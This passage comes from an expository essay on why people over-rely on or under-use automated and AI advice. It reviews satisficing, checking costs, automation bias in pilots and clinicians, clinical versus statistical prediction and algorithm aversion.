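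So most of these students satisficed, but it is less clear that they did so optimally. They sensibly settled for less when the sums were harder, since checking each option took more effort. But their stopping levels also rose with the length of the list, which makes no difference to the best level in the formula that Caplin and colleagues derive. The values in the experiment averaged about $4, with large ones increasingly rare. If the students were stopping optimally and cared only about the average payout, a level of $10.05 on a shorter list implies that working out one simple sum cost them about 32 cents of effort, while a level of $16.38 on a longer list implies a cost of about 6 cents. The sums were equally hard in both cases, so it is hard to see why the cost would differ by a factor of five.

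Simon's account fits this better, because he expected aspirations to rise where good options are plentiful, and a longer list usually contains more high values. The experiment with random payment times also fits his account. A choice made late in a round was less likely to count, so the best stopping level fell as time passed. The researchers found no evidence that the students' levels fell, and they suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that does reasonably well in many settings.

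### Making the best of a limited mind

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths bring optimisation back, but apply it to the choice of how to think, given the limits of the human mind. For each method the mind could carry out, they take the expected value of the resulting decision and subtract a penalty for the time and computation the method is expected to use. The resource-rational method is the one with the highest score. Researchers do this calculation and compare the result with what people do. People don't have to do it themselves, since evolution or experience may have led them to a good method.

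On this view, an apparent error can be a reasonable way to save time. Lieder, Griffiths and others have applied the idea to anchoring, one of the errors in the Nairobi experiment. On their account, people start from the irrelevant number and adjust it in small mental steps. Each step takes time and improves the estimate less than the last, so it makes sense to stop while the estimate is still too close to the irrelevant number.

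But if that is why anchoring happens, people should usually adjust further when a mistake has worse consequences. Enke's students in Nairobi did not, even with a month's income at stake. Perhaps they doubted that adjusting more would bring them closer to the true figure, which is sensible for someone who doesn't know whether it is higher or lower. The account can explain their behavior only with an extra assumption like this about what they believed.

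Gigerenzer defends simple rules more strongly than Lieder and Griffiths do. They treat a shortcut as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy, while he argues that a shortcut can be more accurate than a complex method. One of his favourite examples is a 2009 study in which Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 elaborate methods of dividing money among assets with the rule of putting an equal share in each. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 did consistently better than the simple rule.

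The elaborate methods do badly because they must estimate so much from past data. For 25 assets, an investor may need to estimate 25 average returns, 25 measures of how much returns vary and 300 measures of how pairs of assets move together. Each estimate contains some error, which the method treats as information. An equal split requires no estimates, so it avoids this error. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets. The complex method should do better when data are plentiful and the world is stable, which is why Gigerenzer judges a rule by how well it suits the setting where someone uses it.

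Similarly, in the hundred invented cases at the start, always following the aid would have given one more right answer than the person's case-by-case choices. But that rule suits only someone who is bad at judging when to follow the aid.

### When a check is worth three minutes

The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose a piece of advice is wrong with probability p, and a check would correct a wrong answer with probability q. An uncorrected error costs L, and the check costs c. Checking is then worthwhile when

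p × q × L > c.

Suppose an error causes an hour of extra work, and a check takes 3 minutes and corrects six errors in ten. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes. If 20% are wrong, it saves 7.2 minutes on average and is well worth doing. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 8%.

A person who believes the rate is 5% when it is 20% will skip checks that would each have saved more than four minutes overall. They have weighed effort against benefit correctly but started from a false belief, though an observer might call them lazy. Telling them to try harder doesn't correct that belief.

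If they checked more when the stakes went up, that would not prove laziness either. With two hours at risk instead of one, a check is worth 3.6 minutes even to someone who still wrongly believes the 5% figure, so they would start checking.

The rule also helps explain why the miser view accounts for some errors much better than others. On the abstract card problem in Nairobi, thinking for longer corrected hardly any mistakes, and when q is that close to zero, even a very large L does not justify the effort. But when someone looks up a legal citation, q is close to 1 and the search takes minutes. For the Louisiana lawyer, p was plainly high as well, so checking would have been well worth the effort.

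The rule is harder to use than it looks, partly because the average error rate can mislead. Suppose one answer in ten looks odd and has a 32% chance of being wrong, while the others have a 2% chance. The average is still 5%, so someone relying on it would never check. Checking an odd-looking answer saves 11.5 minutes on average, while checking any other saves less than one. A sensible person would therefore check only the odd ones, provided they noticed them.

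The other is that the loss may fall on someone else. If the checker bears only 20 of the 60 minutes lost to an error, then even at a 20% error rate a check saves the checker an average of 2.4 minutes and takes 3. Skipping it saves the checker a little time but loses other people more. In the New York trademark case, for example, the lawyer didn't check the citations and the client lost by default.

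In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use a mathematical model to show that help from a machine can lead people to think harder. In the model, a decision maker with limited attention chooses how much of it to use, and a machine supplies accurate but incomplete information that takes no attention to obtain. The machine leads the person to think harder when they are most stretched, for instance by time pressure or several tasks at once.

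The checking rule gives a rough idea of why. For example, a careful examination might take a hurried doctor the equivalent of 15 minutes. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient she would send home is ill. With q and L as before, examining the patient saves 3.6 minutes, so she doesn't. If a machine's reading raises the chance to 50%, the examination saves 18 minutes, so she now has a reason to think further and examines the patient.

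*Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human’s workload, too* (2023), a press release from ESMT Berlin, where two of the researchers work, says that machine learning at work "always improves" the accuracy of human decisions. That is true in the researchers' model, where the machine's information is accurate and the person uses it well. The improvement isn't guaranteed for a worker whose assistant sometimes makes things up.

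### Ten seconds slower

If people save effort sensibly, they should have a fair idea of how much effort they are saving. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with 2,691 participants and simple tasks that require little help, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or summarising a short passage. The tasks varied in difficulty, but all took less than five minutes. The chatbot in the study was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

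In the first study, one group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and another group did the tasks with a chatbot available directly below the answer box. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while the second used it for 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. They may be right, but the first group was stating a preference, and people who would never open a chatbot to add two numbers might still try one that is already open. Some participants used it only out of curiosity or to check an answer.

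The second study is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or to use AI. A separate group predicted how long the tasks would take each way. They expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the easy tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. The group predicted the times for working alone well, but expected the tasks to take half as long with AI as they did. Much of the time with AI went on writing the prompt, which a faster model would not shorten, even though people copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions.

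The effort ratings in this study give the sensible-economy view some support, but the case that people deliberately accepted a delay to save effort is weak. People who used AI rated the work as less effortful, at 1.74 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.36 for those working alone, and someone who dislikes thinking might reasonably accept a small delay to avoid it. But the predicted saving was also too large, at 0.90 points when the real one was 0.62. In the first study, where people could choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. The case is especially weak because participants in the third study often said they had picked their method because it was faster.

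That third study looked at whether experience corrects the mistake. Some participants did two tasks with AI and others did two alone, and then everyone chose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Two tasks is very little experience, and Yu and colleagues accept that people may have just carried on with what they had been doing. Still, the result raises doubts about a view that relies on people learning good habits.

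These people lost only seconds and had no large reward for getting the choice right, so the study is weak evidence of how carefully anyone would weigh a decision that could waste an hour of their time. It does show how the sensible-economy view can fail even when people follow it. Someone who expects to save nearly a minute is right to use the chatbot, given that expectation, but the expectation is wrong by a factor of seven.

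### Costs that nobody can see

Critics object that this view can be used to justify any behaviour. Its defenders can explain both checking and not checking by assuming that the check took little effort in the first case and a lot in the second. Nobody can directly observe how burdensome a person finds mental effort, so defenders can always assume a level that makes the behaviour rational.

Simon's version has the same weakness. Caplin and colleagues note that satisficing makes no testable prediction about final choices unless the order of search stays the same, because whatever a person picks could have been the first good enough option they saw. They therefore also had to record the students' provisional choices.

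Almost any pattern of giving up a search can look rational if we assume that time spent searching comes to feel more burdensome, but that assumption can be tested. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009) had people search for a wage offer in conditions that did not change, so the lowest wage worth accepting, judged by earnings alone, did not change either. But the lowest wage participants would accept fell sharply as the search went on. The researchers suggest that time spent searching came to feel more burdensome. They tested this against a rival explanation, that people react to the total they have already spent, and report that both further experiments and statistical analysis supported their explanation.

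The Nairobi experiment is a harder test of this view. Among students offered the same pay, those who spent an extra minute on a question were about one percentage point more accurate. With a bonus of $130, that minute could be worth as much as $1.30, or about 1% of a month's income for many of these students. It is hard to believe that they disliked a minute of thought enough to give up that much money. If another minute would have helped a particular student, that student stopped too soon, but a comparison between students does not prove that it would have.

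The obvious defence is that the students didn't know this. Most were confident in their answers, so they saw nothing to gain from another minute. They acted on a false belief, like the person who thinks that 5% of the answers are wrong and the people who expect a chatbot to save them a minute. Explaining early stopping by false beliefs makes the view easier to test, because researchers can ask people what error rate or time saving they expect and compare it with the real one. It also makes the view less reassuring, because people may act sensibly on their beliefs about their tools even when those beliefs are wrong.

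Mistaken beliefs about how often advice is wrong can last a long time. Simon's house seller learns from every offer, including the ones he refuses. A person who accepts answers without checking learns much less, because an undiscovered error looks the same as a right answer. Someone who believes the error rate is 5%, and that checking isn't worthwhile at that rate, will stop checking and may never find out that the rate is 20%.

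## The view that over-reliance comes from monitoring reliable machines

The first two views treat checking as something people choose to do or skip. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, ask whether anyone can keep checking a reliable machine for long. If people can't, whoever gave them the job is mainly at fault.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. Operators usually have to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can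 monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can require operators to log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An alert operator may still be unable to tell whether the machine is right. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can follow its work in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, even though the company installed the computer because it did not think human judgement was good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover. The operator must then take over in an unusual situation, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

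The lawyers who filed invented citations did not have this second problem, since they could have looked the citations up. They might have had trouble staying alert, if most of the citations they had checked before were real.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its standard vocabulary. People misuse automation when they rely on it too much, and disuse it when they neglect automation that would help them. Designers and managers abuse automation when they introduce it without enough thought for its effects on the people working with it, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a pilot's over-reliance may result partly from an engineer's decision years earlier.

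### Twenty minutes of steady service

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether people monitor a machine less well when its reliability is constant. Participants had to catch the failures of an automated monitoring system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers called this the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Complacency here means checking less than the failure rate and the stakes warrant.

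They also found that people who had nothing to do but monitor the system caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So Bainbridge's claim about vigilance seems too strong, at least for a laboratory session in which failures come fairly often. An operator in a real plant may wait months for one. People in the experiment could monitor the machine well, but did it less well when other work competed for their attention.

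Competing tasks can't fully explain over-reliance, though. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found automation bias in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on scans or interpreting a heart trace.

The difference between constant and variable reliability also fits the sensible-economy view. People have more reason to check a machine when they don't know how well it is working today than when it has behaved the same way all session. Separating the two views requires knowing what people believed about the machine, and researchers asked participants about this in a later experiment.

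### A hundred events, twelve of them traps

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a basic flight simulation, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each.

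Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions, and the other half had only the instruments. The aid failed to announce six events, so missing one of these was an omission error. On six other occasions its instruction contradicted the gauges or the map, so following it was a commission error. The researchers had told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

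| Type of event | Number | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The last two figures for the silent and wrong-instruction events without the aid follow from the averages and totals that Skitka reports.)

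The aid helped overall, with a net gain of about five correct responses. People using it gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. But people without the aid hardly ever missed the six events for which it gave no prompt, while people with it missed 2.44 of them on average. People with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

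The aid's value depends on how often it fails and how much harm the failures do. If people had kept responding at the same rates, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. It would also have disappeared at 12% if an error on an event where the aid failed did 1.8 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. In a cockpit, such an error might do far more harm than that, since a pilot can recover from a late radio call more easily than from shutting down a healthy engine.

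The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students thought it announced only 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were correct, by about the same amount. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they skipped checks because they believed the aid nearly always worked. If they thought one instruction in five was wrong, a glance at the accurate gauge on the same screen should have seemed well worth the effort. One possible reply is that the students were earning course credit and lost nothing by making mistakes.

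These results also don't fully fit the miser view. Students with the aid reported putting in as much effort as the others and did no better on the joystick task, so there is no sign that they saved attention and used it elsewhere. But they may have relaxed without realising it. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. In her summary, Skitka describes people who rated the aid most reliable as the least likely to err, but the negative correlations in her table indicate the opposite. Doubting the aid therefore seemed to reduce errors, though not enough to protect the average student from them.

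In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Sharing the monitoring with a partner made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Telling students that they must check each instruction did not reliably help. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

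This difference makes sense if the two errors have partly different causes. A wrong instruction gives people something to suspect at a particular moment, and people who have been warned know what to do about it. When an aid gives no signal, nothing prompts suspicion, so people have to watch the gauges all the time, and knowing that they should does not keep them attentive.

### The engine fire that wasn't

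Students in a basic simulation might behave differently from professional pilots, who have training and, in real flight, their own lives at stake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Mosier and others in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. Of the pilots using a traditional paper checklist, 25% followed this advice, which shows that people can follow bad advice from paper too. With an automated checklist, 75% did.

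In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots experienced in highly computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. One failure was a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire, yet almost all shut down the engine. In interviews, the same pilots said they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down.

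When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to remember signs that had not been there. Someone who knowingly takes a shortcut should be able to say they didn't look, but these pilots seem to have believed they had seen confirmation. The message may have shaped what they thought was on the panel, or they may have added the signs to their memory later to make sense of what they had done. Either way, asking pilots whether they checked will not reliably reveal whether they did.

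Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making pilots accountable would help. Assigned accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people check more, or careful pilots may just tend to feel responsible. The researchers only looked for this pattern after the experiment, so it is suggestive at best.

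In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students. Holding them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. An experimenter's instruction may have added little for professional pilots because, unlike the students, they were already accountable for their flying. If so, part of the over-reliance in student experiments comes from low stakes, as the effort-based views would predict. Over-reliance may be smaller in people who take the task seriously, but it still occurs, as the pilots who shut down the engine show.

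Reliance also depends on what people are held accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software for predicting reoffending was especially reliable but still preferred to use it because it reduced their personal and professional risk. In the United States, doctors who depart from the recommendations of a prescription-monitoring system called NarxCare may be flagged as overprescribers. For these people, following the machine is the safe choice even when they suspect it is wrong, so more accountability of this kind would make them defer more.

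### How checking fades

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed that complacency and automation bias share a cause in how people allocate attention.

On this view, over-reliance begins when a system has worked well and its operator has other tasks that need attention when the automated one seems not to. The operator looks at the raw readings less often, or looks without taking them in. Usually nothing bad happens, because the machine is right. The operator has then got more done with no apparent harm, and has even less reason to look next time. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". When the operator notices a failure, trust drops sharply and checking resumes, but trust then slowly recovers and the process can start again.

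Unlike the trap at the end of the last section, this process does not require a false belief. An operator may know the failure rate and still let their attention drift, because each decision about where to look next is small and people make it without thinking about the failure rate. That would explain how Skitka's students could underrate their aid and still follow it. The model also allows for "looking without seeing", which may have happened to some of the pilots.

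But that flexibility makes the model hard to test. Attention clearly failed if an operator never looked at the gauge. An operator who looked at it and followed the aid anyway may have had a subtler lapse of attention, or may have seen the conflict and trusted the aid more. Recording where people look would not settle which of these happened. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that Parasuraman and Manzey themselves found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors neglect the contrary information or give it too little weight.

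The model does explain why rarer failures can be harder to catch. If a machine fails on average once in every 50 uses, practically every operator will have encountered a failure after 500 uses. If it fails once in every 1,000, about 61% of operators will have encountered none by then, so most will meet their first failure after a long record of checks that found nothing.

Even people who check only when it is worth the time can let more errors through when a machine improves. The earlier 3-minute check caught six in ten errors, each of which would waste an hour, so it was worthwhile only when more than about 8% of answers were wrong. If an assistant gets 10% of 1,000 answers wrong, the user checks them all, catches 60 of the 100 errors and misses 40. With a better assistant that gets only 5% wrong, checking is no longer worthwhile, so all 50 errors get through.

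The user still loses less time with the better assistant. With the other one, checking 1,000 answers takes 3,000 minutes and the 40 missed errors waste another 2,400, while the better assistant's 50 errors waste 3,000 minutes in total. But a passenger or patient who bears the losses from errors is worse off with the better machine. A presentation on a NASA training site describes the same trade-off for automation in general: the more a system does, the greater the benefits when it works and the greater the problems when it fails.

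Bainbridge advised against deliberately making failures more frequent to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She thought machines should at least fail obviously instead of declining gradually. She also thought the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

John Lee and Katrina See's influential 2004 paper on trust in automation set a different goal, which researchers call calibrated trust: people should trust a machine as much as its abilities warrant. Calibration is difficult partly because people start with high expectations. In a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and others, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Even after participants were told that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had,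 explaining why it might err increased their trust in it.

However, matching trust to average reliability would not have solved the problem in Skitka's experiment. The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so correcting their belief would have meant telling them to trust it more. They needed to know which instructions to doubt, and they could have found out by checking the gauges.

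### Second opinions in medicine

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians often have both a machine's advice and the information needed to check it. In a 2017 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system with automated alerts. In simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no alerts. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. This closely matches the aviation results, and difficulty can't explain it because the cases were simple.

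Experience does not reliably protect people from over-reliance. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and others had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, though less experienced readers were more likely to follow them. In the 1998 cockpit study, by contrast, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. A plausible reason for the difference is that expertise helps people recognise bad answers, but years of working with a dependable machine make them less likely to check for them.

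In a 2025 study by Emely Rosbach and others, 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they abandoned their own view for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times, so the experts gave up a correct assessment in about 7% of cases.

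Time pressure did not make this more common, though it did make the resulting errors larger. If over-reliance came mainly from a lack of attention, hurried experts should have given in more often. But the study used the two-stage design, so it left out the stage at which Parasuraman and Manzey expect attention to fail first.

### Whether it is a bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx argue that these cases involve two different faults. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person attends to that evidence but follows the machine anyway. The medical students who looked up too little showed the weak form. The three researchers classify the pathologists' 38 bad changes of mind as the strong form.

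They regard the weak form as negligence when the stakes are high, because the person ought to have looked. But they count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could reasonably have recognised the conflict. If the job leaves no time to check, they don't call the resulting error automation bias. This excludes some errors that the human-factors account would include, since that account treats workload as one of the main causes. The exclusion is sensible for assigning blame, because an operator shouldn't be at fault for failing at a task nobody could do. It is less helpful for explaining the error, because attention may drift in the same way under a reasonable workload and an unreasonable one.

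The strong form is more controversial. A sceptic can say that a pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the AI do well is rational to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system's abilities justify, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few people with such incomes, but accepts its high-risk rating because the AI has usually been right. If the rating is wrong, they say, the decision was biased, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case.

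The loan example is convincing because of what the officer knew, and would be just as convincing had the rating been right. The pathologists are a weaker example. They could not have known which of their 67 changes of mind would help, so calling only the 38 harmful ones biased judges them by information they lacked. It is fairer to ask whether changing their minds was a bad policy. On these figures it did slightly more harm than good, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance.

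A 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and others is better evidence for Jovchevski and colleagues' view. Participants studied a stranger's record in a game and judged whether that person would cooperate, then received advice before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The label "AI" was enough to change what many of these participants did, even though they had already formed a definite view and had the evidence for it in front of them.

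The philosophers think strong automation bias is wrong for reasons beyond the errors it causes. A person who defers despite contrary evidence may act on beliefs that don't fit together, and may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. People in high-stakes jobs also have a duty to use their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably does much better than people at something people can't verify. That exception could become very large as systems improve, and a patient may reasonably care more about getting the right diagnosis than about whose judgement produced it. The duty is easiest to defend where human judgement still catches the machine's errors.

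Skitka's simulation was such a case, so "bias" is a fair word there even though the aid was usually right and improved the average score. If students had used the aid's correct prompts and watched the gauges as well as the unaided group did, they would have got about 95 events right instead of 89. Their errors consistently followed the aid's wrong prompts or its failures to prompt. "Bias" fits less well where no independent gauge exists, because following a usually reliable machine is then more like trusting a good weather forecast.

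Alberdi et al. (2009) object even to the term "over-reliance", because it suggests a cause that may not be there and can lead organisations to the wrong remedy. They note that managers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which deal with only some of the causes. In Skitka's second experiment, for example, training did not reduce omission errors.

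## The view that people too often ignore good advice

Researchers in an older tradition than those covered so far worry more that people reject a machine's correct answers than that they accept its wrong ones. Psychologists were already comparing experts with simple formulas in the middle of the twentieth century, and the experts were seldom more accurate.

### Two ways to read a file

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways to turn a set of facts about a person into a prediction. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with the example of parole in Pennsylvania, where a board considers offenders with maximum sentences of two years or longer once they have served half. Members of such a board could read each file, discuss it and form an overall impression, which Meehl called the clinical method. Or they could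 give points for a few recorded facts, such as age and earlier convictions, with weights based on how previous parolees behaved. This is the statistical, or mechanical, method, and anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same score.

Meehl had only about 20 comparisons of the two methods. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl had 136, and reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The experts' share varies with who counts and how, and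 a summary quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* puts it at no more than 5%.

Roughly half the studies were therefore close to a tie. But a tie still favours the formula when it costs less than an expert's time. The formula is also consistent, whereas an expert may weigh the same fact differently on different days. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, concludes that his original verdict has held up well.

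The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to accept the answer from "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" instead of their own.

### When an objection is worth acting on

One compromise is to let experts override the formula when they think it is wrong. This often lowers accuracy, for a reason that has little to do with how clever the experts are.

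Suppose a rule for answering yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time. Overruling it either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one, so a person who overrules it improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. Because the rule is right four times as often as it is wrong, the person must be four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to break even.

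| Accuracy of the rule | Wrong answers per 100 | How much likelier an objection must be when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 20 | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 | 9 times |
| 95% | 5 | 19 times |

The person in the hundred invented cases disagreed with 10 of the aid's 20 wrong answers and 20 of its 80 right ones. They were twice as likely to disagree when the aid was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its errors. But if they had acted on every disagreement, they would have got 70 cases right instead of the aid's 80. As an aid becomes more accurate, a person has to be better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones before acting on their disagreements improves the results.

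### Thirty per cent of the way

Many judgements are amounts, such as a price or a probability, and people can move part of the way towards advice. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a student thinks that a person wrote 40% of a news article and a computer wrote the rest. An adviser says 80%, and the student settles on 52%. The weight given to the advice is (52 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it fully would give 1.

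The right weight depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

(student's error)² / [(student's error)² + (adviser's error)²],

where "error" means the typical size of a miss. Two equally accurate people should meet in the middle, at a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the student's, the weight should be 0.8, and the student in the example should move to 72%.

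*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and others in which people, on average, gave advice substantially less weight than their own judgment. Psychologists use the term "egocentric discounting" for giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. One plausible reason is that people know their own reasons for an answer but not the adviser's.

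Discounting advice does little harm when the adviser is no better than the person. Suppose both typically miss by 20 points. Someone who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 will typically miss by 15.2 points, compared with 14.1 at the best weight. If the adviser improves and typically misses by only 10, keeping the weight at 0.3 reduces the person's typical miss by less than one point, to 14.3, while the best weight would reduce it to 8.9. People who hold this view therefore expect discounting to matter more as machines get better.

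A low weight is sometimes correct, though. If the adviser's typical error is twice the student's, the right weight is 0.2. The average can also mislead, because someone who fully adopts half the pieces of advice and ignores the rest has the same average weight, 0.5, as someone who always settles halfway between their own estimate and the adviser's.

### After the machine makes a mistake

If people discount all advice, their giving little weight to a machine's answer does not show that they are biased against machines. But in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found algorithm aversion in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes.

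This reaction would be harmful because even a good rule makes visible mistakes. Someone who uses an 80% accurate rule ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If people abandon the rule after a single mistake, nearly everyone will soon stop using it, including people whose own judgement is right only 70% of the time.

In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. Allowing small adjustments can therefore reduce under-reliance with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the algorithm's forecasts typically miss by 10 points and a person's by 15. If the person makes random adjustments of about 5 points to the algorithm's forecasts, the adjusted forecasts miss by about 11.2, which is slightly worse than the algorithm alone but much better than the person alone.

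In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation. People in their studies gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person.

These findings can both be true, because someone may trust an algorithm more than a stranger and still trust themselves more than either. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes work by Radosveta Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants relied too little on both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. She attributes this to a reluctance to give up the decision. In a related study with Michel Tolksdorf, showing people how well the AI performed increased their reliance on it but rarely removed their wish to stay in control. That wish would also help explain why people are more willing to use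 an algorithm when they can slightly adjust its output.

Experience with an algorithm also affects whether people take its advice. Someone who has just watched it fail has information that a first-time user lacks. But in a 2021 forecasting study by Ibrahim Filiz and others, cited by Irlenbusch, aversion fell as participants learned how the algorithm's record compared with their own. People may become averse when they see an algorithm's error in isolation, and less so when they can compare its errors with their own.

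According to Fu and Hanaki, Noah Castelo and others found in 2019 that people are more averse to algorithms on tasks they consider subjective than on tasks they consider objective.

### What the word "AI" does to advice

Much of this research predates chatbots, and people may feel differently about advice from "an AI" now that many of them use one every week. In the cooperation game described earlier, from *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), the label "AI" made people follow advice too readily, which suggests that aversion had given way to overreliance.

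Fu and Hanaki found a milder version of the same thing. In 2023 and 2024 they had 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate how much of each one a person had written. People had written ten, the early language model GPT-2 had written another ten, and the rest were a mixture. After answering, each student saw an estimate from ChatGPT or another student, then answered again. The researchers paid the students for accuracy.

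On average, students gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.592 and other students' estimates a weight of 0.326, though the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 100% means no error, ChatGPT scored 72.1%, the student advisers 71.9%, and the participants' own first answers 70.8%. With sources this similar, the best weight for either kind of advice should be near 0.5. So the students seem to have underused each other's advice much more than they overused ChatGPT's.

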